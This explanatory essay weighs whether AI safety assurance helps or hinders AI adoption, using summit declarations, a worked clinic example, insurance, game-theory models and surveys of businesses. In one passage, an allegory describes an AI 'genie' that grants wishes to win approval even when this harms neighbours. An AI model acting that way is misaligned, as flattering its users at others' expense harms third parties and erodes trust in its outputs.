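# Do AI Safety and AI Adoption Conflict? Safety Assurance, Inclusion and Access to AI

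## Why did AI safety and AI adoption come to be seen as rivals?

AI safety means preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems, ranging from everyday errors and discrimination to catastrophe. AI adoption means the regular use of these systems by people, firms and public services in their work. Most governments want both. Since 2023, their representatives have disagreed at a series of international summits about whether pursuing safety helps or hinders adoption. Some officials and researchers argue that testing gives people grounds to rely on AI, so more of them use it. Others argue that safety rules add cost and delay, shield the largest companies from competition and leave poorer countries behind.

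### Terms

An example makes the terms easier to distinguish. Suppose a rural clinic with one nurse, a doctor who visits twice a month and a patchy mobile signal is choosing a chatbot to help with diagnosis.

The nurse worries mainly that the chatbot will give wrong advice, for example by missing a stroke or answering poorly when a patient describes symptoms in a local language. This is deployment risk, which depends on how and where people use a system. The model behind the chatbot may also be able to help someone plan a biological attack, a danger that exists wherever the model runs. This is model risk, which comes from what a system can do. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) defines AI safety broadly enough to include both, from catastrophic misuse to bias. Not everyone uses the term so broadly, and part of the later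 dispute comes from this difference in definition.

Assurance means testing, auditing or certifying a system so that others have grounds to rely on it. The clinic cannot do this itself. It can take the developer's word or look for third-party assurance, which comes from a body independent of both developer and buyer, but such bodies are scarce. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a group of 40 scientists and other experts, observed that AI has no standardised independent assessment like that for medicines and aircraft, so assurance of safety depends largely on the developer's goodwill. The nurse may trust the chatbot anyway. Trust is a user's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is whether the system deserves it. Users can easily trust a language model more than it deserves, because they often take confident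 wording as a sign of accuracy.

The clinic has access once it can obtain and use the chatbot, which depends on its price, the connection, the languages it handles and what the developer and governments permit. Adoption comes later, when the nurse consults it routinely. Inclusion is wider than either, and concerns whether groups and countries at risk of missing out can use AI, benefit from it and help set its rules. A country can have plenty of access but little inclusion. The panel warned that states relying on foreign models may gain the tools but lose practical control over their standards, safeguards and local fit. It also cited a United Nations count of 118 countries, mostly in the Global South (developing and emerging economies), that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance.

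### From technology to outcomes

The same panel described a chain through which AI affects an economy: technology, access, adoption, diffusion and economic outcomes. Technology determines what is possible. Access determines who could use it, but creates no economic value by itself. An organisation adopts AI by building it into its work, which takes skills, usable data and changed routines. AI then spreads unevenly across firms, sectors and countries, and the pattern of this diffusion shapes productivity and jobs. The panel named four frictions that hold back adoption: high upfront costs, uncertainty about risks and returns, difficulty finding a worthwhile use, and resistance to change.

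Safety work could act on every link, in either direction. The table marks the places, using the clinic; the entries are possibilities.

| Stage | At the clinic | How safety work could help | How it could hinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | A developer builds the model | The developer finds dangerous errors before release | Testing takes time, and the better model arrives later |
| Access | The clinic can obtain the chatbot | Tests reveal which versions work in the local language | A developer or government withholds the model, or a supplier leaves the country to avoid compliance costs |
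| Adoption | The nurse uses it every day | A credible test result reduces uncertainty about relying on it | Checks raise the upfront cost, and the clinic waits for approval |
| Diffusion | Neighbouring clinics take it up | Many countries accept one test | Each country demands its own |
| Economic outcomes | Patients recover and return to work sooner | Fewer patients suffer from wrong advice | Patients go without a useful tool in the meantime |

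The adoption row explains much of the disagreement. The panel's frictions include both upfront cost and uncertainty about risk, and an audit could reduce the uncertainty while raising the cost. The panel did not estimate their relative size.

Safety is also only one of several influences on how much people benefit from AI. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can lead to blindness. The panel attributed the benefit to combining the software with an existing care network, which ensured that patients received follow-up treatment. A perfectly safe chatbot would achieve much less in a clinic that had nowhere to refer patients. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, said in a United Nations (2026) press release that "the benefits land where institutions, skills and data already exist."

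Some evidence suggests that restrictions inside a product can raise its value. The panel described a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. In mathematics practice, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than students without AI. Students with a safeguarded tutor, which gave hints and led them through the reasoning step by step, did 127% better. In a later assessment, students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, and the safeguarded tutor reduced this harm. The experiment measured learning but did not test whether schools would adopt the safer tutor more readily.

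### The summits

Wiaterek and colleagues trace the supposed trade-off to the changing rhetoric of the AI summits, which moved from safety at Bletchley Park to innovation in Paris and developmental optimism in Kigali. This describes the speeches and titles fairly, but the declarations changed less.

The British government convened the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives its purpose as identifying next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. It is remembered for its warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".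 It also includes most of what later summits are credited with adding. The signatories wanted public trust so that AI could realise its potential, "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, and help for developing countries to build their own capacity. But both items on the agenda at the end concern the risks of frontier models, so the declaration supports adoption without setting out a plan for it.

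By the Paris summit of February 2025, which followed one in Seoul, the organisers had replaced "safety" in the title with "action". In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), the US vice-president told delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He argued that restricting AI development now would paralyse a promising technology. He also argued that it would favour incumbents, who he said are very often the ones demanding regulation most aggressively, so governments should ask whom a proposed safety rule benefits. Finally, he warned that compliance costs can drive suppliers away. Some smaller firms had blocked European users rather than comply with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

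The argument about incumbents deserves an answer, since a large company can absorb the cost of an audit more easily than a start-up can. The example of the blocked users is weaker evidence against AI safety, because the GDPR is a privacy law and Vance gave no figures. He also supported some limits on access for the sake of security, promising to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse and to block adversaries' paths to dangerous capabilities.

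More than 50 countries, including India and China, signed the Paris statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Krishnamurthy's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reported this under a headline about sidelined discussions of risk. Later accounts differ on the summit's focus. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) groups Paris with Bletchley and Seoul as meetings that stressed frontier risks and guardrails. Vance's speech and Krishnamurthy's report are evidence against that grouping, although the article in The Week also says the Paris declaration prioritized "safe, ethical, open, and inclusive" AI.

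Two months later African governments met in Kigali with a different concern. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, opened the summit by saying that "Africa must not be just a market for AI but an active player" (Ochieng, 2025, *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa*). More than 50 states signed a declaration, reproduced in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), whose commitments deal mostly with talent, data, computing power and markets, and include a $60 billion fund. Wiaterek and colleagues found that it gave comparatively little attention to systemic risk, and the text supports this. The signatories promised no programme for testing models, and the closest they came was regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out products under a regulator's supervision. Yet they did not present safety as an obstacle. They listed safeguards against harm among their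 guiding principles, cited the Bletchley outcomes, and aimed to lead the world in "ethical, trustworthy, and inclusive AI adoption".

India called its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit. The declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), is largely about access, adoption and diffusion, and the word "safety" does not appear in it. A section on "secure and trusted AI" covers many of the same concerns. In it, the participants called secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits", and recognised a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks. All of the initiatives are voluntary. The ministry lists 92 endorsers, including the United States and Britain, which had both declined to endorse the Paris summit's statement, and China.

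The American delegation's speech was much sharper than the text the delegation endorsed. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, welcomed the summits' move from safety to action to impact, but doubted that it was more than cosmetic. A policy focus on safety and speculative risks, Kratsios said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy". Yet he did not include safety rules when he listed the barriers to adoption in developing countries. The additional barriers he named for them were money and technical skill. For the United States he named regulatory uncertainty and a lack of trust, and said that earning that trust required frameworks to safeguard the public interest, including protections for children and workers. Under a broad definition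 these are safety measures. Kratsios discussed them as a matter of trust and kept the word "safety" for risks he considered speculative, so his disagreement with Wiaterek and colleagues is partly about vocabulary. It is also partly substantive, because he rejected global governance of AI outright.

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the General Assembly had set it up to follow through on a commitment in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. Kratsios had already described it in New Delhi as a forum that kept up an atmosphere of fear. Guterres's opening speech expressed fear and hope in about equal measure. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he warned of machines acting with ever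 less human oversight, then described a mother in a rural clinic whose cancer a fast scan reading had caught in time. He made safety his first priority and capacity for developing countries his third.

Guterres's case for joining safety and adoption was about trade. When countries agree on how to test systems, "safety travels with the technology"; when they do not, incompatible rules raise costs and protect no one. He had made the same argument in New Delhi. The Statesman's *UN chief Guterres calls for Science-led global AI governance* (2026) reports his example of an Indian start-up that could expand abroad because other countries shared its benchmarks. This argument supports common tests but does not settle how demanding they should be. Guterres also asked that no company deploy a system open to children without child-specific testing and independent oversight. Such a rule would hold some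 products back, at least for a time, and he defended it as protection that children need. The delegates' concerns leaned towards access. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026) records delegations from 163 countries and lists capacity, infrastructure and the bridging of AI divides among the recurring themes, along with human rights and the protection of children.

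### Three separate claims

The claim that AI safety and adoption conflict combines at least three claims that need different evidence, though speakers on both sides tend to treat it as one.

**Safety work slows the development of AI.** This was Vance's main charge. Evidence of this would include postponed releases, cancelled training runs and researchers moved to other work. The clinic would wait longer for a better chatbot, but its current one would work as before. People disagree about whether such a delay is bad. The UN panel found that capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them, and someone who gives that finding much weight may welcome a slower pace.

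**One claim is that safety work slows the use of AI that already exists.** The likely causes are approvals, audits and purchasing rules. The argument from trust responds to this claim in particular. If certified chatbots spread faster through clinics than uncertified ones, that would count against the claim, but it would be almost no evidence about the speed of frontier research. Despite their difference in tone, Kratsios and Guterres both hold that people take up technologies they have reason to trust, though neither offered data. Safety work can also slow adoption at first and speed it up later, for example when one clinic waits six months for a test result that neighbouring clinics can then use without waiting.

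**Safety work narrows who may use AI.** More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, by the panel's count, but adoption in the Global South still lags far behind. Much of that gap has nothing to do with safety, since a quarter of the world's population is offline. But developers have also begun to deliberately restrict access to models that exceed their own risk thresholds, and in 2026 they limited some models with strong hacking abilities to selected organisations. The panel expects national security concerns to keep the most powerful systems from many potential users. Kratsios complained about an earlier American rule, since repealed, that limited AI exports and put India in a second tier.

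Safety and access conflict most directly in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A clinic with a suitable computer could run such a model on the premises and keep its patients' records there, and the producer could never revoke the clinic's access. But because users have their own copies, the producer also cannot see or stop a user who removes the safeguards.

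## How could safety testing increase adoption?

In September 2025, five months before the New Delhi summit, Wiaterek and colleagues argued that safety helps adoption. They had in mind the governments of developing countries, which want to adopt AI before the gap with richer countries widens but have the least money to recover if something goes wrong. In their view, these countries need safety and security for innovation to last, and the alternative is "rapid but fragile adoption".

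Part of the paper's argument concerns the cost of failure. In 2022 a ransomware attack hit more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies and, by the paper's figure, cost the country about 2.4% of a year's GDP. AI that helps attackers could make such losses more common. The paper also puts the cost of cybercrime to African countries in 2021 at 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion, but these numbers cannot both be right, because together they imply a GDP of only about $41 billion for the whole continent. The sounder Costa Rican example shows that insecure systems can be expensive, but not that securing them leads more people to use them.

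Wiaterek and colleagues argue that safety testing could increase adoption by building trust. In their view, people adopt a technology when they believe it will reliably help them and do no harm, whether or not they understand how it works. They give the example of M-PESA, a Kenyan mobile-money service whose institutional backing and security reassured its users. Without a comparison to a less secure rival, the example cannot separate the effect of security from that of price or convenience. They also cite the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never operated, as a warning against ignoring local risks. An early safety assessment might have saved that money, but perhaps by persuading the government not to build the plant.

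These examples do not show how testing would change what buyers do. It could do so in several ways, some of which work only under certain conditions.

### Telling good products from bad

A buyer who cannot tell good tools from bad ones has to treat each as average. If the average is poor enough, the buyer rejects even the good ones. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American slang for a defective car.

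Suppose the rural clinic gains 100 from a diagnostic tool that works and loses 150 from one that fails. If 60% of the tools on the market work, the expected value of buying one is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 150 = 0. Buying takes some effort, so the clinic does not buy. Other clinics reason the same way, so the makers of good tools sell nothing.

Now suppose that an independent laboratory tests every tool, and that the test passes 95% of good tools and 20% of bad ones. Out of every 100 tools, 57 good ones and 8 bad ones pass. A tool that passes is therefore good with probability 57/65, or 0.877, and has an expected value of about 69. Clinics buy the tools that pass because they have better information, even though the tools themselves haven't changed.

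If 90% of tools work, however, testing reduces adoption. Without the test, a tool has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 150 = 75, so clinics buy every tool. With the test, they buy only the 87.5% that pass. They miss a few good tools but avoid most of the bad ones, which raises the expected value per tool on offer to 82.5.

| | 60% of tools work | 90% of tools work |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tools adopted without a test | 0% | 100% |
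| Share adopted with the test | 65% | 87.5% |
| Chance that an adopted tool works, with the test | 87.7% | 97.7% |
| Value per tool on offer, without a test | 0 | 75 |
| Value per tool on offer, with the test | 45 | 82.5 |

Testing therefore raises adoption where trust is too low, and helps clinics choose better tools where trust is already high. Using the same figures, clinics that have no test buy only if more than 60% of tools work. With the test, they buy the tools that pass as long as more than 24% of all tools work. If more than 96% work, most of the tools that fail the test are actually good, so clinics would do best to ignore the result. This test increases adoption when between 24% and 60% of tools work, and reduces it when between 60% and 96% do.

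Whether testing is worthwhile also depends on the fee. A test is worth up to 45 per tool to a clinic in the poorer market but only 7.5 in the better one, so a fee of 10 would be worth paying only in the poorer market.

The effect of safety testing on adoption depends on what clinics believe about the tools. Wiaterek and colleagues observe that public trust in AI is already high in developing countries, and they expect safety measures to speed up adoption further. But if people already trust AI enough to use it, testing should mainly change which tools they use, rather than whether they use AI. The prediction could still hold for hospitals, banks and ministries, which may be warier than the public.

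*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar model on 330 people. Each participant made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake or a patch of skin was cancerous, and could hand any of them to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants knew nothing about the systems. Others saw an accuracy label that was informative but imperfect, because a third of the bad systems also scored well on it.

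The labels helped people choose better systems. When 60% of the systems were bad, participants who saw labels earned about 24 more coins per ten decisions than those who did not, with each correct answer worth 30 coins. But the labels had no significant effect on how often people used AI. In theory, participants in this market should have avoided AI without labels and used it with them, but they handed over roughly half of their decisions either way. Even when 90% of the systems were bad, they handed over about a third. Another group faced that same market with full information, so they could identify the one good system with certainty, but they used AI for only 58% of decisions.

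The experiment supports the claim that testing improves people's choices, but provides little evidence that it makes them use AI more. However, the participants were playing for small sums, and a clinic that could lose a patient may be more reluctant than they were to use an untested tool.

### Legal and insurance risk

Companies that buy AI also worry about lawsuits. On a panel at the New Delhi summit, Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, described their reasoning: "We're the ones who will likely be sued if this goes wrong" (transcript in Digital Watch, *How Trust and Safety Drive Innovation and Sustainable Growth*, 2026). A recognised test could give such a buyer evidence that it took reasonable care.

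Testing could also help an insurer set a price. If 60% of tools work, 40% of untested tools fail, so an insurer that covered the clinic's whole loss of 150 would have to charge at least 60. For a tool that had passed the test, the premium could fall to about 18. The clinic's expected gain would still be about 69, but it would no longer risk a loss that might force it to close. For a small organisation, avoiding that risk could matter more than the expected gain.

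*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, applies this reasoning to whole industries. Firms improve their practices to get lower premiums, and as those practices become standard and cheaper to follow, more firms are willing to use AI. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* recommends that insurers base both cover and price on evidence of good AI governance, much as cyber insurers already set minimum requirements.

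Many insurers are instead excluding AI from their policies. *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (LaPorte, 2026) reports that American state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from standard liability policies. A blanket exclusion applies whether or not a tool has been tested, so it removes this reward for testing. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* reports that some insurers have begun to look at a company's AI practices before offering cover, but that people in the industry expect standard approaches to take time because AI has so many uses.

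Testing does not lower legal risk for everyone, nor should it. Givens gave the example of hiring software that screens out applicants above a certain age. American law already forbids this, but an applicant who never hears back has little way to know it happened, let alone prove it. Givens wanted impact assessments and disclosure so that existing law would have some effect. These would give some protection to an employer with a fair tool, while an employer with a discriminatory one would face more lawsuits and have good reason to stop using it.

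### Procurement and portable tests

A clinic with one nurse cannot evaluate ten chatbots before buying one. Givens compared this with driving. People can drive without being experts in engines because product liability and other laws reduce how much they have to check themselves. John Edwards, the UK's information commissioner, said on the Digital Watch panel that businesses want to show customers they deserve trust, but asked "by what metric?" Regulators can supply a common metric, such as a required assessment of how a product handles personal data. Singapore has taken a less formal approach. Denise Wong, a deputy commissioner of its data protection authority, described early standards for good AI that are meant to support a market in assurance without a general AI law.

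Sharing a test also makes it affordable. Suppose testing one tool costs 2,000. If 60% of tools work, the result is worth 45 to a single clinic, which would not pay for the test alone. The result is worth 2,250 to 50 clinics together, so they would gain by splitting the bill, although each would prefer the others to pay. A government could pay instead, or buyers could insist that the developer pay, but a developer who pays has a reason to look for a lenient tester. Whoever pays may have to do so repeatedly, because AI products change quickly. Amanda Craig of Microsoft told the panel that people need to trust both today's technology and a governance process that keeps up as the technology changes.

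The same arithmetic applies to countries, and matters most for small ones. In a country with only 20 such clinics, a separate national test would cost 2,000 but be worth only 900. If the country requires one anyway, the developer may never offer the tool there, whereas accepting a result from elsewhere would give its clinics the same information at almost no extra cost. This is a practical reason for the common tests that Guterres called for in Geneva.

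A test result from one country does not always hold in another. A tool that passed the test abroad works there with probability 0.877, but the clinic should buy it only if its chance of working locally is above 0.6. If a third of the tools that work abroad fail on local languages or diseases, that chance drops to about 0.58, and the clinic should decline. Wiaterek and colleagues warn that generic global frameworks often miss such local weaknesses. Countries can probably share tests of whether a model could help someone plan a biological attack, since the answer depends little on where the model runs, but they cannot rely as much on foreign tests of medical advice.

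### Avoiding a backlash

A failure at one clinic can affect others that never bought the tool. Suppose 90% of tools work and clinics buy them untested. Then a chatbot misses a stroke, newspapers report it, and clinics come to believe that only half of all tools work. They stop buying, although the tools are as good as before. If a trusted test existed, clinics would keep buying the tools that passed, because even with their new belief they would expect such a tool to be worth about 57.

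In this example, testing prevents adoption from collapsing in bad times, though it slightly reduces adoption in good times. This may be the best way to interpret Wiaterek and colleagues' contrast between fragile and lasting adoption. The example also suggests that developers left to themselves will spend too little on safety, because the maker of the faulty chatbot bears only part of the damage while its competitors also lose sales.

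It is uncertain how often this happens with AI. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists how scandals and publicised failures affect developers' incentives as a question for future research. Certification could also make a backlash worse, because a scandal over an approved tool could discredit the test as well as the tool. Where 60% of tools work, about one in eight of those that pass the test is bad.

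### Users, developers and regulators

The clinic example treats the share of good tools as fixed, but developers decide how much to spend on safety, and they may spend more if customers or regulators reward it. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues modelled this as a game with three groups in *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024). Users adopt AI or decline it, developers make it safe or unsafe, and regulators enforce the rules or neglect them. The model comes from evolutionary game theory, in which people tend to copy others in their own group who are doing better.

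In the main simulations, a user gains 4 from adopting safe AI. Each adoption brings the developer 4 in revenue and the regulator 4 in funding. Making AI safe costs the developer 0.5. Enforcement costs the regulator 0.5. Punishing an unsafe developer costs the regulator another 0.5 and the developer 1.5. Unsafe AI gives the user a fraction ε of the benefit of safe AI, and ε is negative if it does more harm than good.

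| User | Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts | Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Adopts | Safe | Neglects | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Adopts | Unsafe | Enforces | 4ε | 2.5 | 3 |
| Adopts | Unsafe | Neglects | 4ε | 4 | 4 |
| Declines | Either | Either | 0 | −0.5 if safe, 0 if unsafe | −0.5 if enforcing, 0 if not |

With these payoffs, regulators do better by neglecting enforcement, whatever the others do. Without enforcement, developers earn 4 from unsafe AI and 3.5 from safe AI, so they stop making safe AI. Users then adopt unsafe AI if it still benefits them on balance, and adopt nothing if it does net harm. Larger fines do not help, because regulators who neglect enforcement do not impose them.

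The user in the game faces the same choice as the clinic. If a share *y* of developers make safe AI, adopting is worthwhile when *y* + ε(1 − *y*) is above zero. The clinic gains 100 or loses 150, so its ε is −1.5 and the threshold is *y* = 0.6, the same 60% as before. But *y* now depends on what developers and regulators do.

One of two remedies Alalawi and colleagues tried was to have governments reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. With these payoffs, a reward above 1 makes enforcement worthwhile as long as there are unsafe developers to catch. When developers respond by becoming safe, the reward disappears, regulators relax and unsafe AI returns. Some runs of the model repeated this cycle indefinitely. In the simulations with finite populations, rewards produced some safe development and trust only if unsafe AI still had some value to users. If unsafe AI did users net harm,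 they never adopted AI.

The other remedy was conditional trust, in which users could see each regulator's reputation and adopted AI only under regulators that enforced the rules. A negligent regulator lost its funding because nobody adopted the products it was supposed to oversee. With an enforcement cost of 0.5, this produced safe AI, effective regulation and full adoption, even where unsafe AI would have been harmful.

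It stopped working when the researchers raised the cost of enforcement to 5, more than the 4 that regulators earn from adoption. Conditional trust then reduced adoption in cases where unsafe AI still had some value, because users refused imperfect products that would have helped them. So the model is consistent with both sides of the dispute, since demanding proof of safety increases adoption if proof is cheap and can reduce it if proof is expensive. Alalawi and colleagues therefore recommend that governments build their own capacity to evaluate AI, subsidise promising evaluators and help the public learn which evaluators are reliable. Their model leaves out the possibility that developers will move to countries with looser rules, which was one of Vance's objections in Paris.

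Users in this game make a single decision, whereas real users return to the same product and learn from experience. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) has users deal with the same developer over ten rounds, and defines trust as checking less often. Some users always adopt and never check, while others never adopt. Some check every round and stop using the product after a bad result. Others check only a quarter of the time after three good rounds in a row, and others give up after three bad rounds but still check occasionally.

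In the simulations, a sale is worth 4 to the developer, safety costs 0.5, and the penalty for unsafe AI is often as low as 0.1. With that penalty, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, while a safe one earns 3.5. If the user always checks, the unsafe developer makes one sale in ten rounds and averages 0.39 per round. On these figures, a developer earns more by being safe once about 11% of users always check, even if the rest never do.

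Checking takes resources, so when nearly all developers are safe, users who never check do slightly better than those who do. Checking then declines, and unsafe AI becomes profitable again. In one set of simulations, when checking took few resources, developers built AI safely despite the low penalty. When it took a moderate amount, safety rose and fell in cycles. When it took a lot, users at first trusted developers without checking, developers took advantage of them, and adoption collapsed.

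Bashir and colleagues identified three stable outcomes. In the first, nobody adopts AI and developers make unsafe AI, which is stable if unsafe AI does net harm. In the second, everybody adopts unsafe AI, which is stable if it has some value to users and the penalty is below the cost of safety. In the third, everybody adopts safe AI, which is stable if the penalty is above the cost of safety. Where unsafe AI is harmful and penalties are high, both non-adoption and safe adoption are stable, so a market can remain without trust even though the rules are good enough to support it. Published audits and independent evaluations could help by making it easier to check whether AI is safe.

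Neither model has yet been tested against data on real users, developers and regulators. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, replayed the three-group game with language models in each role and found them generally less trusting and less cooperative than the theory predicts. In single-round games, conditional trust made GPT-4o agents more willing to adopt AI but made Mistral Large agents refuse it. This is better evidence about those two language models than about people, but it suggests that the benefits of conditional trust depend on how the players respond to incentives.

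### When a system should not be deployed

If governments justify testing by its effect on adoption, they seem to have no reason to test when adoption would be higher without it, as in the clinic example's market where 90% of tools work. Judging laboratories by the adoption rate can also lead a government to choose a worse one. In the market where 60% of tools work, if the laboratory passed 80% of bad tools instead of 20%, clinics would buy 89% of tools instead of 65%, because a tool that passed would still be worth about 10 to them. But they would use four times as many bad tools, and the value per tool on offer would fall from 45 to 9.

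Adoption is an even worse guide when the harm falls on people other than the buyer. Suppose that each bad tool also does 600 worth of harm to outsiders, for example because criminals can misuse it. With the original, stricter test, clinics gain 4,500 from every 100 tools on offer, while the 8 bad tools that pass do 4,800 worth of harm to outsiders. Without the test, clinics would have bought no tools, so there would have been no gain or harm. The test therefore leaves society worse off by 300, even though it gave clinics good reason to buy. Model risk can work this way because a test designed to benefit clinics may not cover dangers to anyone else.

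Lewis-Sandy (2026), in *The Two Genie Game*, reaches a similar conclusion through an allegory. Villagers choose between two genies, which stand for AI systems. One grants wishes to win the villagers' approval, even when this harms their neighbours. The other audits each wish for harm, and may change or refuse it. As villagers compare experiences, the auditing genie can take over the village, and they do not switch back afterwards. Whether this is good for them depends on the audit, which guarantees less harm only as the audit itself measures it. If it gives little weight to something the villagers care about, they can end up worse off with a system that passed every check. They are also stuck with any harms that appear only after the takeover.

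Defenders of the argument can reply that they never meant adoption to be the only reason for safety. They are addressing officials who already want adoption and think that safety stands in the way. They can tell these officials that tested tools will spread faster and still hold that nobody should sell a dangerous one. Wiaterek and colleagues count the costs of attacks and other failures as a reason for safety, separate from the benefits of trust. Guterres argued for common tests, but he also demanded that humans make the high-stakes decisions in justice, health care and policing, and that international law ban weapons that select and kill people without human control. Neither demand depends on adoption. On a smaller scale, Singapore's government similarly prohibited AI deepfakes of candidates during elections while encouraging a market in assurance for many other uses.

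The reply is sound, but it narrows the original claim by Wiaterek and colleagues that investments in safety are "not obstacles but rather enablers" of sustainable innovation. Safety measures are, and should be, obstacles to systems that nobody should deploy. The argument from adoption therefore applies only to systems that governments have not ruled out. Even for these, a government should judge a test by the benefit and harm that result from it, including harm to people who don't use the system, because adoption can rise while people become worse off.

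## Do people and firms use AI more when it has been assured?

If doubts about safety keep people from using AI, non-users ought to mention them when someone asks. Most firms give a different reason.

### What non-users say

In the summer of 2025, two-thirds of Canadian businesses had no plans to use AI in the coming year. In Statistics Canada's *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2025), 78.1% of these firms said AI was not relevant to their goods or services. They could give more than one reason, but only 8.1% mentioned privacy or security, 3.2% bias, and 2.2% laws that prevent or restrict the use of AI. The last figure suggests that regulation is not the main obstacle in Canada.

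*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* instead describes low literacy and low trust as "the binding constraints" on confident use. Low literacy fits the survey of firms, because a firm that does not know what AI can do may well call it irrelevant, and 11.3% said they lacked this knowledge. Low trust is harder to find in the firms' answers. The government's evidence for it comes from a survey of the public, in which Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries. The government itself writes that when firms see no benefit in AI, this is "not resistance; it is a translation problem", though some of these firms may be right that they have little use for it.

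Measured AI use also depends on how the question is worded. The US Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". According to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, some respondents skipped the question because they did not think of their business as producing either. In late 2025 the bureau began asking about "any business function", and measured use nearly doubled, to 18%. Statistics Canada also asked about goods and services, so some of the firms in its 78.1% may have had uses for AI in bookkeeping or email that they did not count.

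Even with the same wording, estimates of AI use depend on whose use they count. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) estimates that 18% of American firms use AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared several surveys and found estimates of up to 78%. A claim that assurance raises adoption therefore has to specify whether it means more firms, more workers or more frequent use.

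British firms also cite lack of need most often. Lack of need and limited skills are the most common barriers in the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, and Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026) puts them at 71% and 60%. Ethical concerns were less common but mattered most to the firms that had them, followed by high costs and unclear regulation. The number of firms that name a barrier can therefore understate how much it matters to those firms.

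Other surveys find more concern. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported a YouGov poll of small British firms in which 49% of those not planning to use AI cited data privacy and security, six times the Canadian figure. Differences in the questions and in the firms that answered probably explain much of the gap, since the two countries are not that different. The table also includes a newer Canadian survey, Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), which covered all firms, including those already using AI. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

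| Reason or barrier | Canada 2025, firms with no plans | Canada 2026, all firms | UK government survey | YouGov, small UK firms with no plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No need or relevance | 78.1% | 40.0% | 71% | — |
| Limited skills | 4.6% | — | 60% | — |
| Cost | 4.7% | 10.6% | — | — |
| Privacy or security | 8.1% | 13.4% | — | 49% |
| Ethics or bias | 3.2% | — | — | 19% |
| Law | 2.2% | — | — | — |

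American evidence on why firms don't adopt AI is consistent with the official Canadian and British surveys. In North Carolina, firms not planning to adopt AI most often told the Census Bureau that it was "not applicable" to their business, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Lack of knowledge was the second most common reason.

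These answers suggest that assurance could increase adoption somewhat. Suppose certification persuaded every Canadian firm that in 2025 had no plans to use AI and mentioned privacy, security, bias or the immaturity of the technology (7.6%). If no firm gave two of these reasons, that would be 18.9% of the firms without plans, or about 13% of all Canadian businesses. Only 14.5% were planning to use AI, so that share would nearly double. The true effect would surely be much smaller, because many of these firms probably also saw no use for AI, and a certificate would not satisfy all the others. But when few firms use AI, persuading even a small share of the rest can noticeably raise adoption.

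Assurance might matter most to firms that have already found a use for AI. A firm has little reason to think about data leaks from AI until it does something like connect a chatbot to its customer records. In the 2026 Canadian survey, 30.0% of businesses with at least 100 employees named cybersecurity or privacy as a barrier, compared with 11.6% of those with fewer than five. The information and cultural industries used AI more than any other sector, at 42.3%, and also had the largest share of firms with such concerns, at 30.9%, so these concerns did not stop many of them from using it.

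Regulatory concerns follow a similar pattern. In the information and cultural industries, 21.9% of firms named them as a barrier, as did 17.6% in health care and social assistance. These firms may want clearer rules as much as fewer rules. In the UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), 53% of businesses were aware of regulatory guidance on AI but only 19% found it clear.

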